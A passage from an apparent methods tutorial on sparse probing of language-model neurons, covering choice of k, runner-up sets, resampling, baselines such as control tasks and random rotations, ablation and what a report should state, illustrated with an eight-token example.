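Held-out scores are a better guide. *ESSI* uses the smallest k that reaches 95% of the full probe's held-out accuracy, and a researcher can apply the same rule to neurons. But accuracy makes the rule too lenient when positives are rare. If 11% of examples are positive, a probe that always predicts no passes whenever the full probe's accuracy is below about 93.7%, so F1 is a safer measure.

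Even with F1, the chosen k depends heavily on the full probe's score. With OSP's average F1 scores on the Pythia models, the rule would choose k = 3 if the full probe had an F1 of 0.92, and k = 6 if it had 0.94. It is therefore better to report the whole curve along with the chosen k. When k ranges from 1 to 8, a researcher can test every value.

Held-out loss may indicate the right k more clearly than F1, which often changes little from one k to the next. For compound words in early layers of the one-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues found that the test loss fell steadily as k grew, until adding neurons brought no further improvement. They suggest that the k at which the loss stops falling may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the property.

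### The runner-up

A researcher can find the second-best set by adding a constraint that allows at most k − 1 of the winning neurons and solving the master problem again. Every other set of k neurons lacks at least one of the winners, so the constraint rules out only the winning set. All cuts from the first search remain valid.

For the eight tokens with squared loss, k = 2 and γ = 1.25, the new constraint is s_A + s_B ≤ 1. The three existing cuts give {A, C} a lower bound of 1.858 and every other remaining pair a lower bound of at least 1.929. The true objective of {A, C} is 1.858, so it is the runner-up, and proving this requires no further probe fits.

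A report should compare the runner-up with the winner both by objective and by improvement over the empty probe. The runner-up, {A, C}, has an objective 47% higher than the 1.267 of the winner, {A, B}, which looks like a wide margin. The pairs look closer when judged by how much they improve on the empty probe's objective of 4, since {A, B} lowers it by 2.73 and {A, C} by 2.14.

Ruling out {A, C} as well leaves five pairs tied for third place at 2.095: C with B, and C with each of the four distractors. None of these pairs improves on C alone. A tie like this means that the last member of the set adds nothing, and k is probably too large.

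Near-ties also arise when neurons are correlated. Suppose that each neuron in the best set of three has two near copies in the same layer. Choosing one neuron from each of the three groups gives 27 sets with almost the same objective, and sampling noise decides which one wins. Ruling out one set at a time would mean going through the other 26 before reaching a substantially different one. A stricter constraint avoids this by letting the solver choose at most one neuron from each group, and none from the groups that the winning set already uses.

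Collecting all supports within a given margin of the optimum, as Liu and Lodi do, shows which neurons are interchangeable. They propose two summaries of the collection. One is the share of supports that contain a variable. A share near 1 means that a good model can rarely omit the variable, while a middling share suggests that correlated variables can replace it. The other is the smallest and largest increase in training loss, across the collected models, when a variable's contribution is removed. In the example, a 50% margin gives the supports {A, B} and {A, C}, so A has a share of 1, and B and C have shares of one half.

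*GEMSS* (Henclová and Šmídl, 2026) searches for sets that are both good and different. It fits a mixture of probability distributions over the weights, with each component representing one candidate set. The training objective penalises overlap between components, so one fit can return several distinct sets. On a dataset of medical measurements with 132 samples and 222 variables, it found eight sets with F1 scores from 0.92 to 0.95. Listing the lasso solutions with the lowest objectives gave only six sets on the same data, and they were much more alike.

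The F1 scores are somewhat optimistic because each set's score comes from the best of 11 types of classifier. GEMSS also proves nothing about optimality, and Henclová and Šmídl did not test it on neurons. A researcher could use it to suggest alternative sets for a probe, then compare their objectives with the proved optimum.

### Searching again on other tokens

The proof treats the training tokens as fixed. To see how much the result depends on them, a researcher can draw random subsets of the documents, repeat the search on each one and count how often each neuron is selected. Each repeat must rerun the prefilter, or the candidate list will look more stable than it is.

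The example has only eight tokens, so the search can be repeated with each one left out in turn. With γ kept at 1.25, six of the eight searches return {A, B}. Leaving out either token 4 or token 5 makes {A, C} the best pair, with an objective of 1.127 against 1.129 for {A, B}. A probe on {A, C} misclassifies only these two tokens, and they account for about two thirds of its objective on the full data. The wide margin between the two pairs therefore depends on these two tokens.

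Part of this change comes from the ridge term. Removing a token makes the total loss smaller, so the same γ shrinks the weights more strongly relative to the data. Raising γ by a factor of 8/7 corrects for this, and {A, B} then wins all eight searches, by 1.044 to 1.118 in the closest ones. A search on half of the tokens should therefore use twice the γ.

With k = 3 and 50 candidates, 100 exhaustive searches take about 33 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. If each search selects a different set but the held-out F1 hardly changes, the results support the claim that a few neurons suffice, but not a claim about which ones.

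### Comparing with baselines

An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a probe that always predicts the positive class has an F1 of 0.20 when 11% of examples are positive and 0.67 when half are. Half of the examples are positive in three of the collections that Gurnee and colleagues used (gender, political party and whether a person is alive), so a probe can reach an F1 of 0.67 on them without using the activations.

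One check is to shuffle the labels across the examples and repeat the whole procedure, including the prefilter, the search and the refit. The F1 on held-out tokens should then fall to chance level. If it doesn't, information is probably leaking between the training and held-out tokens.

Shuffling the labels also shows how easily a search over many sets can fit noise. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight tokens yes and four no. For at least 12 of them, some pair of the seven neurons classifies every token correctly. These 12 are the true labeling, the labelings that match B and each of the four distractors, and the reverse of each. A perfect training score would therefore occur by chance at least 17% of the time, so eight tokens are too few to show that A and B encode anything.

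Shuffled labels cannot show whether a probe succeeds by recognising particular words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task for this purpose. Each distinct word gets a random label that is used wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising words. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

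A linear probe for parts of speech, applied to representations from the language model ELMo, was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network was right 97.3% of the time on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real task was therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

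ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer. A survey of sparse probes that keeps the most accurate layer for each property could likewise choose a less selective one.

For a yes/no property of words, such as being a verb, the researcher can randomly label each word "yes" with probability equal to the share of positives. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns part-of-speech tags the same way, and points out that a probe could otherwise learn that "walk" is a verb without using its role in the sentence. The method does not suit properties of whole passages, such as the language they are written in, so shuffled labels are the natural choice for those.

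Later work has questioned how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may look nothing like natural language and may be trivial, since a lookup table solves it for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Given these objections, it is safer to use selectivity to compare probes on the same data than to treat it as proof.

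Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes are less prone to memorisation because they have little capacity. A three-neuron probe has only three weights and an intercept, so it cannot store thousands of word labels. An exact search adds some freedom by choosing the neurons, but picking one of the 19,600 possible triples from 50 candidate neurons takes only about 14 yes/no decisions.

**Random neurons.** Comparing the selected neurons with random ones shows how much the selection itself adds. One random set should come from the candidate list and another from the whole layer, because the prefilter that produced the list already favours neurons that differ between the classes. Gurnee and colleagues also used k random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer as a baseline.

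A random rotation tests whether individual neurons matter or whether any directions in the layer would work as well. The researcher multiplies all the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix and repeats the filter, search and refit on the new axes. The rotation must mix the whole layer, because if it mixed only the chosen neurons with each other, the probe could undo it exactly, and even the ridge term would stay the same.

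The compound-word test described in the first section, where single neurons did better than random mixtures of neurons, is a test of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues also compared sparse probes of different sizes and found that those on real neurons generally had a lower test loss than those on random mixtures. They expect the true difference to be larger than they measured, because their task only required telling a phrase such as "social security" from phrases that share one of its words, and correlated clues in the context probably helped the mixtures.

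### What several neurons together can mean

When a probe on one neuron does poorly and a probe on three does well, the model may store the property in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the property may instead be a union of narrower properties or a composition of several independent ones.

The researchers give being an athlete as an example of a union. They found separate neurons that were active on the names of athletes from particular sports. A probe for "athlete" could add these neurons together, although none of them represents athletes in general. Judging by average activations across the vocabulary, most of the neurons responded to a sport as a whole, including its athletes. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canadian topics.

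The feature "living female soccer player" is an example of a composition. A model could represent it with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. Each neuron alone would be a poor probe for the feature, but the three together would be a good one.

The activations on individual tokens help to tell these cases apart:

| Explanation | On positive tokens | On negative tokens |
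|---|---|---|
| Superposition | The neurons are active together | Each is active on a mix of unrelated things |
| Union | Usually only one is active | All are mostly inactive |
| Composition | The neurons are active together | Each is active on one meaningful part of the property |

Counting how often the neurons are active together can distinguish a union from superposition or composition, but it can't distinguish superposition from composition. To do that, someone has to read the text on which each neuron is active alone and judge whether that text has a common theme. Neurons in the same set can also play different roles, as A and B do in the eight-token example. A negative weight is a reason to look for such a pair before describing a neuron as representing the property.

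### Removing the neurons and searching again

A probe with a small k may leave out neurons that carry the same information as the chosen ones. Gurnee and colleagues mention this weakness of sparse probing and recommend iterative pruning. This method repeatedly removes the chosen neurons and searches the rest until the remaining neurons no longer predict the property. The filter should refill the candidate list after each round so that the list does not shrink.

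In the example, removing A and B leaves C and the distractors, and the best objective rises from 1.267 to 2.095, so no pair without A and B performs as well as {A, B}. But pruning also misses the runner-up {A, C}, because it removes A. Henclová and Šmídl saw the same weakness in tests with three known sets of ten variables. Removing variables and searching again recovered the relevant variables less well as the sets overlapped more. The F1 score for the variables found fell from 0.69 with no overlap to 0.54 when the sets shared eight variables, while GEMSS scored between 0.84 and 0.91. Pruning and the runner-up search therefore complement each other.

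An exact search can also include redundant neurons, because doing so can reduce the ridge penalty. Suppose the list contained an exact copy of B, called B′. With k = 3 and γ = 1.25, the best set would be {A, B, B′}, with an objective of 0.900, lower than the 0.984 for {A, B, C}. The copy adds no information, but splitting a weight equally between two identical neurons halves its ridge penalty. Before counting the neurons in a set, a researcher should check the correlations between them.

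### Silencing the neurons

A probe shows that information is present in a layer, but testing whether the model uses that information requires changing its activations. In an ablation, the researcher fixes a neuron at zero on every token and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues silenced single neurons that are active on text in a particular context, such as French. Silencing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss in other contexts hardly changed, which suggests that these neurons matter specifically for their context. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so it may use more of them to process each context.

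Gurnee and colleagues silenced individual neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive, and then had the model classify people by these facts. The ablations had very little effect. The researchers suggest that earlier layers may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that other neurons may compensate for the silenced one. The neuron could have a good probe score in either case.

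Other neurons can compensate when one is silenced, so a researcher with a k-sparse probe should silence the whole set at once as well as each neuron separately. Silencing k random neurons with similar average activations shows how much damage any ablation of that size does. *ESSI* also weakens the selected features and then tests whether a probe on all the layer's activations can still detect the concept. If it can, the set did not hold all the information. *ESSI* notes that later parts of the model may restore the concept even when this probe fails, so the final test has to be on the model's output.

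### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the search and to see which of these checks the researcher made. The eight-token example would give this report:

| Item | Eight-token example |
|---|---|
| Training data | Eight artificial tokens, four positive |
| Candidates | All seven neurons, no filter, activations centred but not rescaled |
| Objective | Squared loss, equal token weights, γ = 1.25, k = 2 |
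| Search | Cutting planes, three probe fits, no time limit |
| Result | {A, B}, upper and lower bounds both 1.267, empty probe 4 |
| Runner-up | {A, C} at 1.858 |
| Other values of γ | {A, C} wins below about 0.56 |
| Resampling | {A, B} in all eight searches with one token left out and γ rescaled to 10/7 |
| Held-out F1 | None, because the search used all the tokens |
| Baselines | At least 12 of the 70 balanced labellings also allow a perfect pair |
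| Ablation | None, so no claim about what a model uses |

For a real layer, the researcher should also report the model and layer, the source of the text, the hardware, the solver and its time limit, and the rule for choosing k. If the researcher searched many layers or properties, they should report how many, and whether the case they present was the best of them.
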